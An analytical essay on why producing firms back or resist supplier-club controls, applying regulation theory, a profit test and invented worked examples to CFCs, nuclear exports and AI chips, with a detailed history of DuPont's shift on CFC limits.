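# Why producing firms support or resist supplier-club controls: CFCs, nuclear exports and AI chips

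## When can a restriction pay the firms it restricts?

A supplier club is a small group of countries that make most of a product and agree on common limits to its production or export. Because so few countries make the product, their governments can restrict the world's supply without other countries' consent. Companies usually do the manufacturing, though, and they can help with the limits or fight them. Here, "producer" means the firm that makes the controlled product, not the government that controls it.

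The Montreal Protocol of 1987 began as an agreement among a few dozen countries, including the main producers, to cut output of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. It later grew into a nearly universal ban. Output and use of such chemicals have since fallen fast, and *Governing the Invisible Commons*, a paper on the treaty, projects that the ozone layer will return to its normal range towards the end of this century. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting governments set up after India's nuclear test of 1974, publishes guidelines on what its members may sell abroad and on what conditions. No treaty covers chips, but the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them since October 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan added limits on sales of their own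 machines in 2023.

Governments write such a limit, but they depend on the producers to make it work, partly for their technical knowledge. According to Falkner, in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005), governments never seriously considered running their own research programmes to find replacements for CFCs during the ozone talks. The chemical companies did that research, so diplomats largely adopted the companies' view of what was feasible. Falkner calls this "technological power". He grants that ozone depletion lent itself to a technological solution more than most environmental problems do. Barring a country from buying a chip requires no invention, but it does require someone who knows which specifications matter, and that person often works for a chip company.

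Governments also need data on who makes and buys what. The CFC makers reported their production through a system that their trade association ran. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes that system as reliable. Governments need data even more when a rule depends on who the buyer is, because of the risk of diversion, in which a legally sold product is moved to a buyer or use that the rules forbid. The seller may know about the reseller, the delivery address and any unusually large order well before customs officers do.

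A legislature has to pass the law or ratify the treaty, which is much easier when no organised industry is campaigning against it. Then the firms have to comply. Falkner points out that the CFC makers could have tried to sabotage the treaty country by country during implementation, as firms often do with other rules. Instead, they pooled their toxicity testing.

### Product controls and buyer controls

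A product control restricts making a product or selling it to anyone, as with CFCs. A buyer control restricts selling a product to certain countries or customers, as with AI chips and China. The difference matters to the firm mainly because of what happens to its customers. A refrigerator factory that can no longer buy CFCs still needs a refrigerant, and the CFC maker can sell it a permitted substitute. A chipmaker whose government has closed a market can't sell a substitute there, so its customers go without or buy from another supplier.

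Product controls and buyer controls also tend to move prices in opposite directions. A product control cuts supply without changing demand, so the price of what is still sold should rise. A buyer control removes a bidder without limiting production, which if anything lowers the price for the remaining buyers. Most arguments about why industries like regulation concern limits on output or entry, so they do not apply to export bans without modification.

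A control can bar one product and still leave the firm another to sell to the same customer. A government may bar the best chips but permit weaker ones, which serve as a substitute for as long as the customer will take them. A nuclear exporter can withhold sensitive nuclear technology (the plants and know-how for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, which can also yield bomb material) and still sell the reactor. So a firm facing any control will want to know what it may still sell to the same customer, and whether a competitor may offer that customer more. A common rule, which binds all competing suppliers alike, removes the concern about competitors because no supplier gains the sales another gives up.

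### Why a firm might want the rule

Economists have thought for half a century that it is fairly normal for a company to lobby for limits on its own business. Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for the industry's benefit. He reasoned that the state has a power to coerce that private citizens lack, and that firms can make money from it. They may seek cash subsidies, barriers against new rivals, measures that suppress substitutes or promote complementary goods (butter producers would like less margarine and more bread), or government help in fixing prices.

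Cash is usually a poor form of government help for an industry's existing firms. Stigler's example is the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers $5 billion a year or more in higher prices. A direct subsidy would have cost the public much less and, at least on paper, left the industry as well off. Stigler argued that refiners preferred the quota because they would have had to share a subsidy with every new company that entered the business to collect it. A limit on quantity protects the firms already in the business. By the same logic, a treaty that caps output of a chemical may suit existing chemical companies better than a grant would.

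Stigler's evidence is thin support for a claim about what happens "as a rule". He first looked at the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railways. Limits were looser where farms had many trucks, where the average rail haul was long (trucks competed with railways mainly over short distances), and where the roads were better. These factors accounted for about half of the variation among states for four-wheel trucks, but only about a quarter for six-wheel trucks, where the effect of road quality was also statistically weak. His second test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists, did worse, as he admitted, with over half of the coefficients not significant. A later essay in ProMarket, the publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, lists overclaiming first among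 the article's five core weaknesses. The economist Sam Peltzman, whose views are summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), accepts Stigler's insight without the absolutism, and holds that rules that on balance improve health or safety can still have anticompetitive effects.

Stigler allowed for regulation that an industry hates, such as special taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but treated it as an exception. He also noted that politics gives powerful outsiders a say in an industry's decisions, as when small towns obtain television channels that a profit-maximising industry would have put elsewhere. In a supplier club the outsiders are foreign ministries, defence ministries and environmental agencies, and they are often the ones who propose the controls. His theory is therefore of limited use for predicting whether governments will propose a control,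 but more useful for predicting how a producer will respond to one.

He also wrote that it is impossible to regulate only one part of a market, just as a union cannot organise only one part of an integrated labour market. If the executives of one state banded together to raise their salaries, employers would recruit in the next state. In a footnote he adds that when regulation raises the price of a product in part of a market, the pressure of the excluded supply is very hard to resist. His evidence is that every occupation in his sample with a national market, including engineers, accountants and scientists, was unlicensed or only partially licensed by the states. The comparison is rough and covers few occupations, but the reasoning seems sound. It is the case for a common rule in supplier clubs, because a country that limits its own producers while others remain free to sell has regulated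 only one part of the market.

According to another essay in ProMarket (2021), Stigler concluded from Mancur Olson's work on collective action that a compact group of producers will organise more effectively than scattered consumers. Suppose a policy gives one firm a million dollars and costs a million people a dollar each. The firm will hire a lobbyist, but none of the million people has enough at stake to read the bill. The same imbalance works against a policy that costs the firm a million dollars and gives everyone else a dollar, and many arms-control and environmental measures resemble this second case. Stigler was more careful than his followers. He cited Olson in a footnote on free riders, remarked that nobody had tested the theory empirically, and offered only as a "plausible" conjecture that more concentrated industries can put more resources into a campaign for legislation.

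If the conjecture is right, governments in a supplier club will face either unusually effective opponents or unusually effective allies, because a club is feasible only where production is concentrated, and concentrated producers lobby best. A few large buyers can also fight a restriction more effectively than several million refrigerator owners can. Among the occupations Stigler studied, only veterinarians had a well-defined set of customers, livestock farmers, and licensing came later in states with a lot of livestock relative to their rural population.

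A firm may also favour a rule that costs it money, provided that the rule costs its competitors more. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when this pays. They imagined one dominant firm surrounded by many small rivals. Some action, perhaps a mandatory product standard, raises the rivals' cost of making each further unit. The rivals cut output, the market price rises, and the dominant firm collects the higher price on everything it sells. It comes out ahead if the price rises by more than its own average cost does. Their model implies the following condition:

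ΔMC / ΔAC > 1 + ε / [(1 − σ) × εₛ]

Here ΔMC is the rise in the rivals' marginal cost and ΔAC is the rise in the dominant firm's average cost. The elasticity ε measures how strongly buyers cut back when the price rises, εₛ measures how strongly the rivals' output responds to price, and σ is the dominant firm's market share. With a share of one half, ε at 0.5 and εₛ at 1, the right-hand side equals 2, so the rule must raise the rivals' marginal cost by more than twice as much as it raises the firm's average cost. If buyers purchase the same amount at any price (ε = 0), the rivals' increase need only be larger than the firm's. If buyers stop purchasing at the slightest price increase, no such rule can pay the firm.

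Salop and Scheffman also show that a rule that raises every firm's costs equally can increase the whole industry's profits if barriers keep new firms out, marginal costs rise by more than average costs, and buyers are insensitive enough to price. Kotchen and Salant (2009), in *A Free Lunch in the Commons*, found that under certain conditions a measure that raises costs for users of a shared resource, such as a fishery, leaves every user better off, even if the measure is a tax whose revenue is never returned to them. Both papers show that such gains are possible, but neither claims that the necessary conditions are common.

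An export ban by a single country reverses the mechanism. It closes a market to the country's own firms, while foreign rivals gain a customer and their costs stay the same. In the model, the foreign firm now benefits from its rivals' disadvantage without having to lobby for the restriction.

Bruce Yandle joined the American government's Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976, where he reviewed proposed regulations. He expected industry representatives to oppose the costly ones, but in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) he recalls that they did not always do so, and that some feared he would succeed in getting rid of the rules. He named his explanation after the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they had the Sunday trade to themselves. *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999)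 argues that durable social regulation needs both groups, one to supply the moral case and one to supply political money, and that the bootleggers care mostly about the details. They would never support a law against drinking on Sundays, because they want to limit competition, not consumption.

Yandle's clearest example of how a rule's details can favour some producers is the American Clean Air Act of 1977. It required costly scrubbers on all new coal-fired power stations, even those burning low-sulphur coal. This removed much of the advantage of low-sulphur western coal, and the interests behind high-sulphur eastern coal welcomed the law, as did most environmental groups. A producer may therefore care less about a bill's general aim than about whether the bill sets a threshold that its own product meets.

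The "bootleggers and Baptists" theory fits product controls well. Maxwell and Briscoe describe the alliance over CFCs as one of "the green and the greedy". Buyer controls have Baptists, who support them on principle, in defence ministries and among arms-control advocates, but few bootleggers, who would profit from them. The firms that gain most from barring a country's purchases may be the young competitors inside that country, which are in no position to lobby the government that imposed the ban. Other customers gain a little if the ban shortens their wait for deliveries.

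Kenneth Oye and James Maxwell combined the ideas of Stigler and Olson and asked which restrictions last. In *Self-Interest and Environmental Management* (1994), they concluded from a set of environmental cases that regulation works best when it gives tangible benefits to the firms it regulates. In what they call Stiglerian situations, the regulated firms gain and lobby for the rule, the costs are spread thinly over many others, and the rule tends to be stable. In Olsonian situations, the benefits are spread thinly and the costs fall on a few, who mobilise against the rule and keep it unstable. Governments can then try compensation, to create artificially the incentives that exist naturally in the Stiglerian case. Their earlier conference paper, *On Reconciling Particularistic and General Interests* (1993), is blunter. In it they write of "cartelization by regulation" at the expense of consumers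 and would-be entrants, and of buying off powerful losers, and they call their own optimism perverse.

It probably is, but it gives governments something to do. It also partly gets around Stigler's objection to cash subsidies. A subsidy attracts newcomers who want a share, but if three companies make the product and a fourth would need ten years to catch up, few firms can claim it. The cases come from environmental management, where the regulated firm usually keeps its customers, so they are weak evidence about bans on particular buyers. A firm can also lose interest in a rule. Yandle observed in 1983 that new technology had made AT&T's protected telephone monopoly less attractive to the company, because the business that regulation barred it from entering had come to offer better prospects.

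### A profit test

The arguments so far can be put into one line of bookkeeping:

gain = substitute profit + scarcity rent + stricter rules avoided − lost sales − sales taken by unbound rivals − compliance cost

Every term is a profit or a cost over the same period, and the gain is relative to what the firm would have earned if nobody had proposed a rule. If the gain is positive, a firm that cares only about money should support the control.

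- Substitute profit is what the firm could earn, with its rivals under the same rule, on permitted products that replace the controlled one.
- Scarcity rent is the extra profit on whatever the firm may still sell, because the rule has made it scarce and its price has gone up.
- Stricter rules avoided is the expected cost of a harsher rule that the firm escapes because this one took its place. A 40% chance of a rule that would cost 100 is worth 40.
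- Lost sales are the profits on the sales that the rule itself forbids.
- Sales taken by unbound rivals are the further profits that go to competitors outside the rule, for instance because they undercut the firm's substitute with the old product.
- Compliance cost covers licences, audits, customer checks, redesigned products and delay.

The formula leaves out factors such as reputation, patriotism and the possibility that one division of a large company may gain while another loses. Most of its terms are also hard to measure. The best figures come from the CFC case, in which Maxwell and Briscoe interviewed officials of DuPont, the largest producer. DuPont projected that the substitutes would sell for five to ten times the price of the two main CFCs. Not all of the increase would be profit, since the substitutes cost more to make and needed hundreds of millions of dollars of investment. But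 the company expected fewer competitors and better margins, and its customers could afford the higher price because the refrigerant was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator.

A one-sided rule can damage the firms it binds. Maxwell and Briscoe give an estimate that American producers lost 20% of the world market because of the American ban on CFCs in spray cans in the 1970s. Most of this was probably lost sales rather than sales taken by unbound rivals. CFCs were expensive to transport relative to their price, so firms made them close to where they sold them. The ban mainly shrank American demand, while European producers kept their own spray-can customers. European firms gained share but may not have taken any American orders. Chips and reactors are far easier to sell across borders, so an unbound rival can take the sale that the controlled firm gave up.

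Yandle gives an example of scarcity rent. In the early 1990s, rules to protect the northern spotted owl restricted logging on 320,000 acres owned by the timber company Weyerhaeuser. They also closed more than five million acres of federal forest to all loggers, and lumber prices rose sharply. Weyerhaeuser earned $86.6 million in the first quarter of 1992, up 81% on the year before, and it employed biologists to look for more owls on land it did not own. One quarter's earnings can rise for other reasons, and Yandle takes the link to the owl from a newspaper report, but an increase is what one would expect when a rule removes far more of the rivals' supply than of the firm's own. Governments may also take back scarcity rent, as Congress did with a windfall tax on CFCs once the phaseout had begun to make them scarce. The tax captured some of the revenue that DuPont might otherwise have kept.

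Firms can benefit from a restriction that helps them avoid stricter rules. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1999) modelled firms that restrain themselves so that consumers, who find political action burdensome, do not demand a law. The same motive can lead a firm to support a mild law to avoid a harsh one. DuPont's officials preferred the compromise in the Montreal Protocol to a faster phaseout under American law alone.

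Compliance costs can also benefit a company that already has a large compliance staff, if they drive out smaller competitors. Conversable Economist mentions the testing that American regulators require for new drugs, which large firms can afford more easily than small innovators, and the 2010 bank rules, after which many smaller banks left the business. In the test, the benefit from reduced competition would count as scarcity rent, and the compliance staff's salaries as a cost.

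### Three worked examples

All the numbers from here on are inventions. They serve only to show how the terms interact.

A chemical firm earns 200 a year on an old product. If a rule ends that product for everybody, the firm will earn 300 on a substitute, 100 more than before. If the rule binds only this firm, rivals will keep selling the cheaper old product and the firm will earn only 100 on the substitute, 100 less than before. The firm should therefore lobby hard for the common rule and against the one-sided rule, even though they differ only in whom they bind.

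In practice the firm will not know in advance whether the rule will bind its rivals. If it expects this with probability q, support pays when 300q + 100(1 − q) is at least 200, which requires q to be at least 50%. A compliance cost of 20 raises the required probability to 60%. The threat of a one-sided rule at home makes support more attractive. If there is a 50% chance that the firm's own government will act alone when talks fail, the firm can expect only 150 without a common rule. A common rule is then worth 150 to it instead of 100, and the extra 50 is the term for stricter rules avoided. An environmental agency may therefore have good reason to threaten a one-sided rule that it would rather not impose.

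A smaller competitor that earns 200 on the old product and cannot make the substitute loses all 200 under the common rule, so it will oppose the rule that the larger firm supports. Maxwell and Briscoe count small producers, especially those in developing countries, as the main losers from the CFC regime, so the industry may not have a single interest. DuPont seems to have made the larger firm's calculation when it changed its position in 1986, though whether it already had the substitute is disputed.

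Reactor sales have a different structure. Two vendors compete for orders from countries that want sensitive nuclear technology along with their reactors. The vendors' profits are as follows, with vendor A's first.

| | B withholds the technology | B offers it |
|---|---|---|
| A withholds the technology | 50, 50 | 10, 90 |
| A offers it | 90, 10 | 45, 45 |

If B withholds, A earns 90 by offering and 50 by withholding. If B offers, A earns 45 by offering and 10 by withholding. So A does better to offer whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore offer, and each earns 45, though each would have earned 50 if both had withheld. This is a prisoner's dilemma. West German industry's 1975 deal to supply Brazil with the whole fuel cycle is the obvious case to compare.

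A common rule would make each vendor better off by 5, but either could gain 40 by breaking it while the other kept to it. A vendor may therefore sincerely favour the rule and still be the first to break it, so its public support is poor evidence of what it will do when offered a large order. To enforce the rule, governments need a penalty greater than 40, or a refusal of export licences that has the same effect.

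The vendors might manage without governments if they competed for orders often enough. Suppose each withholds until the other offers, after which both always offer. A vendor that cheats then earns 90 once and 45 on every later order, against 50 on every order if it keeps to the rule. Restraint pays only if the vendor values the next order at 40/45 (about 89%) or more of the present one. At a discount rate of 5% a year, that requires an order at least once every two years and five months or so. The calculation also assumes that each vendor sees at once what the other has offered, which is optimistic when contract negotiations are confidential. Reactor orders are large and irregular, so private restraint looks fragile here. A third vendor outside the arrangement would make it more so, because the other two would both risk earning only 10.

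The last example is a chipmaker that sells all it can make. It produces 100 chips. One foreign buyer takes 30 of them at a profit of 12 each, and other customers take 70 at a profit of 10 each, for a total profit of 1,060. The government then bars sales to the foreign buyer. If other customers are waiting to buy at the going price, the firm sells them the 30 chips and its total profit is 1,000. It loses 2 on each of the 30 chips, a little under 6% of its profit. In the test, the firm loses 360 in profit from the barred sales and earns back 300 by selling the same chips elsewhere.

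The firm's loss depends on whether other customers are waiting for the chips it can no longer sell to the barred buyer. If there are none, it loses the full 360, about a third of its profit. If it can sell only half of those chips elsewhere, it loses 210. If it can sell them all, but only by cutting the profit per chip to 9 for every customer, it loses 160. Chips designed for one market may not sell in another at any price. The loss can also grow when a shortage ends. If the firm could build enough capacity in two years to serve everyone, the ban would deprive it of a customer from then on, even though it costs almost nothing today.

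For much of the AI boom Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has been in something like this position, yet it has resisted limits on its China sales. The reason may be what happens in later years, since the barred buyer still wants chips and may pay a local firm to develop them. If that firm eventually took 5% of the chipmaker's sales in the rest of the world, the chipmaker would lose another 50 a year, nearly as much as the ban cost it at the start. This loss would count as sales taken by unbound rivals, a term that was zero when the government made its decision. The ban causes the loss only if the local firm would not have grown up anyway.

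## Why did DuPont come to back limits on CFCs?

In the mid-1970s DuPont, an American chemical company, had over half of American capacity for making CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to Maxwell and Briscoe. Researchers at General Motors had discovered the chemicals in the 1920s, and DuPont sold them under the name Freon. They were cheap, nonflammable and nontoxic, which made them very good refrigerants. Manufacturers later used them to propel the contents of spray cans, blow the bubbles in insulating foam and clean electronic parts. CFC-11 and CFC-12 were the most heavily used, and the electronics industry relied on CFC-113.

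CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business. Annual sales were about $600 million in 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, and Falkner puts their share of the company's 1987 revenue at 2%. DuPont could therefore afford to lose the business, though the managers of its Freon division presumably disagreed.

### The pledge and the aerosol ban

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine there. The chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. With less ozone, more of the sun's ultraviolet radiation would reach the ground and cause more skin cancer.

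DuPont and other producers paid for academic research on the theory that CFCs deplete ozone, and asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results. In a *New York Times* advertisement of June 1975, DuPont pledged to stop production "should reputable evidence show" that the compounds harmed health by depleting ozone. The wording comes from *Du Pont*, a hostile 1997 Greenpeace paper, but the company repeated the pledge in 1988. The pledge committed DuPont to little at the time because it didn't say who would judge the evidence. Meanwhile, DuPont warned that industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed more than 200,000 people.

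Maxwell and Briscoe recount that Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans. Other companies followed, putting as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. In 1978 the American government ended most use of CFCs in aerosols. European governments rejected this approach, so ICI of Britain and Atochem of France kept selling CFCs to spray-can makers.

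The American producers now had more factories than they needed. Their inflation-adjusted prices stayed flat for more than a decade, and DuPont had to give its large customers substantial discounts. DuPont cut its manufacturing costs, but not enough to restore its earlier profits.

### The Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy

In 1980, just after the National Academy of Sciences predicted that CFCs would destroy 16% of the ozone layer, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to extend its rules beyond spray cans and eventually to ban CFCs. DuPont responded by helping to organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of companies that made or used CFCs. The users probably added a good deal of political weight, because Congress hears more often from all the makers of refrigerators, cars and electronics than from a handful of chemical companies.

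At first the Alliance had little to do. The public had lost interest once the spray cans had changed, the Academy cut its estimate to between 2% and 4% in reports of 1982 and 1983, and the Reagan administration disliked new regulation. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. Richard Heckert, later its chairman, wrote that substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". They could become a business only if governments took the cheaper CFCs off the market.

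### The turn of 1986

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. No model had predicted such large or rapid losses. Scientists disagreed about whether industrial chemicals or natural causes were responsible. The public found a hole much easier to picture than a declining trend. EPA officials claimed that only an immediate 85% cut in CFC production would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere.

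Two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reassessed the evidence on ozone loss in June 1986. Steed was the Freon division's environmental manager, and McFarland was an atmospheric scientist hired a few years earlier. They knew from industry production data that sales for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the lost aerosol sales, and that output was likely to keep growing by several per cent a year. Maxwell and Briscoe report that when they put this growth into the available models, almost every scenario showed significant ozone loss. The two scientists concluded that the world should hold production at its existing level, and senior management agreed. Steed and Kevin Fay, the Alliance's director, also believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first.

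The company announced its new position that September. In its position statement, the Freon division's director, Joseph Glas, called it "prudent to limit world-wide emissions" and supported a protocol under the United Nations' ozone convention. He based his argument more on uncertainty than on new proof. DuPont had earlier wanted to wait because total production was not growing and it expected scientists to find answers fairly soon. By 1986 production had returned to its mid-1970s level and the company thought the answers might take decades, so waiting had become riskier. This argument is coherent, and it is good evidence that the company's appeal to science was more than a pretext.

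In the same statement, though, Glas raised "trade and economic equity questions" that only countries acting together could settle, and he wanted any further American regulation to be consistent with international agreements. He complained that neither the market nor the regulators had given companies a reason to commercialise substitutes. He estimated that companies could introduce them in volume in about five years if they had the right incentives.

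According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont and other producers understood that even a freeze on production would lead to a phaseout, because customers in growing markets would not stay loyal to a chemical that might run short. Maxwell and Briscoe concede that an outsider might have seen the freeze as a way to prop up the price of a poorly performing product, but they think the move to substitutes mattered more.

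In the United States, DuPont first worked through the Alliance to persuade CFC users, and it waited for the Alliance to announce its own change of position. Falkner's claim that DuPont single-handedly destroyed a united corporate front therefore seems too strong for the American side. The split that opened in 1986 was mainly with the European producers.

### What DuPont stood to gain

DuPont expected fewer competitors in substitutes than in CFC-11 and CFC-12, which were bulk commodities that several companies could make. Maxwell and Briscoe describe a plan to replace the two products with a range of chemicals, each tailored to a particular use and sold in smaller volumes at a higher price. The major producers also planned to specialise in different compounds, which would limit competition among them.

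The plan depended heavily on the price of substitutes. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, DuPont spokeswoman Cathy Forte said that substitutes would cost two to five times as much as CFCs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*. That was well below DuPont's projection of five to ten times. If substitutes replaced only 40% of the old volume, because other customers recycled or switched technologies, revenue would fall by a fifth at twice the old price and double at five times the old price. Profit would also depend on costs, but at the low end of Forte's range, selling substitutes would not have been obviously better than selling CFCs.

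DuPont could also hope to earn more on the CFCs it was still allowed to sell. In August 1988 The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* reported that the EPA projected a gain of about $7 billion for the five American producers from the treaty and the resulting shortages. Congress later taxed away part of the gain from scarcity. A stock analyst told the newspaper that DuPont's CFC profits had already risen by 50% in 1987, but the treaty's cuts cannot have caused that increase because they had not yet begun.

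Fear of a harsher American rule also pushed DuPont to back limits. The EPA and environmental groups wanted a complete phaseout within a decade, while DuPont's officials preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years. The treaty required only a 50% cut by about the end of the century. Lee Thomas, the EPA's administrator, had once called for a 95% reduction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, but then proposed American rules that matched the treaty. He attributed the change to new research. The Alliance, which was formed to stop the EPA, praised the proposal.

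A rule for the United States alone would have left most of the world's production uncontrolled. According to industry estimates in Hansard (1987), the record of the British parliament, the European Community made 440,000 tonnes of the main CFCs in 1986, the United States 300,000 (about 29% of the total) and the rest of the world 290,000. European producers also exported substantial amounts. Industry figures in Hansard (1988) put their 1986 output at 438,000 tonnes and their sales within the Community at 307,000. That left roughly 30% of their output for other markets, so high transport costs had evidently not prevented exports.

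DuPont had already lost a market that its European competitors kept. Its support for the treaty therefore depended on assurances from American officials that no provision would give those competitors an advantage.

### Why ICI and Atochem were suspicious

The aerosol bans had done the European companies little harm. But when DuPont, which had led the industry's resistance, asked for a worldwide limit, they feared that it had made a breakthrough in substitutes. If it had, the limit would take away their product and leave DuPont selling the replacement. How far DuPont had actually got with substitutes is disputed. In early 1987 the European industry reluctantly accepted the case for a limit, but only at a level that allowed some further growth in output. Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations.

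Once governments had signed, Atochem and the other holdouts declared their support, though Falkner says they did so "more or less grudgingly". The treaty would bind them and their rivals anyway, so they had less to gain by resisting. The larger European companies were also equipped to compete for the new market, with research budgets, worldwide sales and some experience with substitutes from the 1970s. Atochem began joint research with Allied-Signal, the second-largest American producer. ICI started work on HFC-134a, a chlorine-free refrigerant, and in 1989 observers expected its first plant to open only several months after DuPont's.

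The producers' pooled toxicity testing may also have eased the suspicion. According to The Scientist's *Industry Briefs*, DuPont, Atochem and six others agreed to share results on HCFC-141b, one candidate substitute, while still competing to manufacture a replacement. A company that has seen the safety data has less reason to fear that a competitor's product is secretly ready, although the data do not cover the competitor's manufacturing process.

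Hoechst, the largest German producer, eventually went further than DuPont. Falkner recounts that it endorsed a phaseout in December 1988, after a parliamentary commission called for a 95% cut, and the following April it set 1995 as its target date. CFCs made up only 0.5% of its turnover, and it was already moving from bulk chemicals to more profitable specialty products. Hoechst and Solvay, the other producer in Germany, then urged their government to seek the same reductions across Europe. Like DuPont, they wanted their competitors to face the rule they had accepted. The British government also changed its position, and by November 1988 it was calling for cuts of at least 85%.

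### Twenty days in March 1988

In 1986 DuPont had supported a ceiling on production, but it had not accepted the need for deep cuts. At the Montreal signing Forte said that the treaty's cutbacks were unnecessary because there was "no imminent hazard to humans or the environment". On 22 February 1988 three American senators challenged the company to honour its pledge of the 1970s. Heckert, by then chairman, repeated the pledge in his reply on 4 March but wrote that scientific evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*).

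On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists that NASA had assembled, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7% to 3%, and by up to 6% in winter. Earlier models had predicted such losses only in the long term. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. He and Steed recommended to the head of the Freon division that the company cut production, because only a near-total end to CFCs would restore the stratosphere. Senior management accepted the recommendation in less than a week, and on 24 March, twenty days after Heckert's letter, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely.

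The announcement gave no date, though DuPont later named the year 2000. The next month, the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* reported that 15 makers of foam food packaging would move sooner, switching to safer substitutes by the end of the year. DuPont was still ahead of its own government, as Thomas did not call for a complete phaseout until September 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

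A Harvard Business School case study treats March 1988 as the turning point. Maxwell and Briscoe argue instead that DuPont merely accelerated a change it had begun two years earlier. The company's spending supports their view. DuPont decided to revive its research on substitutes in 1986, before there was a treaty, and raised the budget to over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. Its competitors were not surprised by the announcement. Mike Harris of ICI said it had been "quite clear" that this class of CFCs would eventually disappear.

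Even so, the announcement was risky, because it committed DuPont to giving up CFCs when the company did not yet know whether the main replacement, HFC-134a, was safe. Steed told the Los Angeles Times, in *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*, that HFC-134a still needed at least five years of testing and that a promising solvent had just turned out to be highly toxic to laboratory animals. If HFC-134a failed as well, DuPont might lose the market to another company. The announcement also alarmed DuPont's allies among the CFC users, who owned billions of dollars' worth of equipment that needed CFCs to run.

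### Science or profit?

DuPont has always said that it followed the science. In *Du Pont's position on CFCs* (1988), Glas wrote that the company's position had evolved with the best available scientific information. Another DuPont official, Dwight Bedsole, told Congress that nobody discussed the financial effect during the week of the decision.

The chronology supports this account. In September 1987, an aircraft flying into the Antarctic ozone hole found chlorine monoxide at about 500 times its normal level in the same place that ozone dropped sharply, according to C&EN (1988), the magazine of the American Chemical Society. The Ozone Trends Panel then found ozone losses over the regions where most people live. DuPont changed its policy nine days after the panel reported.

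The aircraft results are also awkward for DuPont, because scientists had made them public months before Heckert wrote his letter. They concerned only Antarctica, which may be why he did not think them decisive. But the panel's report did not require a phaseout either. As Falkner points out, most CFC users still insisted that the existing treaty was enough, and DuPont could have said the same.

That week, the company's officials also recognised that the panel's findings would soon lead governments to speed up the cuts. Malloy, the vice-president for external affairs, told his colleagues that other producers would publicly leave the CFC business if DuPont did not, and he wanted DuPont to get the credit. Bedsole may well have been right that nobody mentioned money, but by March 1988 the company had been planning its future around substitutes for two years, so there was little need to discuss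 it.

Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that science, politics and profit were all necessary for DuPont to back limits on CFCs. Their evidence comes from interviews with DuPont officials, price records and the company's plans for the substitutes. Their account of the economics is convincing, but they infer the company's motive largely from its interests and from what officials recalled afterwards. They also report that officials denied that expiring patents had any influence. Mostafa Tolba, who led the United Nations Environment Programme, thought the loss of patent protection had helped turn the industry towards newer products. But the CFC patents had run out in the 1940s, so their expiry can hardly explain a change of policy in 1986.

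Falkner is more doubtful about the profits. He notes that the producers fought regulation for over ten years and gave up a profitable niche, and he calls the treaty a second-best solution for them. The disagreement is partly about the baseline. The producers may well have lost compared with a world in which nobody had ever worried about ozone, but DuPont had good reason to think it would gain compared with what producers could expect in 1986, with low margins and the EPA preparing to act.

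On balance, the timing of DuPont's change of position favours the combined explanation. A worldwide ban would have created a market for expensive substitutes in 1980 too, yet that year DuPont set up a lobby group to prevent further regulation. By 1986, scientists had found the ozone hole, CFC production was growing again, and DuPont's staff thought the US government would act if the industry did not. Profit explains the timing less well than it explains the kind of rule DuPont wanted, which was a gradual, worldwide limit that allowed its new products.

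DuPont's use of science changed with its business. While it was defending CFCs, it had stressed the uncertainties in the research. In 1991 its executives took the latest findings from the Arctic to the EPA's administrator and urged him to shorten the phaseout timetable. President Bush then announced that the United States would end CFC production by the end of 1995 instead of 2000.

### Where the plan went wrong

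DuPont had expected to sell the electronics industry a substitute for CFC-113, a solvent that manufacturers had long called essential and that the American military, their largest customer, required them to use. Then in 1988 AT&T and a small company called Petroferm announced that a naturally derived product could clean circuit boards instead. Other manufacturers switched to water-based cleaning or changed their processes so that the boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113, which had been the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business, fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 tonnes in 1992, according to figures in Falkner. An environmental manager at one electronics company said they had preferred to move at their own pace.

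European spray-can makers also disappointed the chemical companies, which had offered them HCFC-22. HCFCs are close relatives of CFCs that still contain chlorine but do less damage to ozone. The spray-can makers instead chose hydrocarbons, which were cheaper and did not harm the ozone layer. Refrigerator makers mostly kept buying from their chemical suppliers, except in Germany, where Greenpeace helped launch a refrigerator cooled by hydrocarbons. By 1996 such models had 90% of the German household market, which hurt Hoechst.

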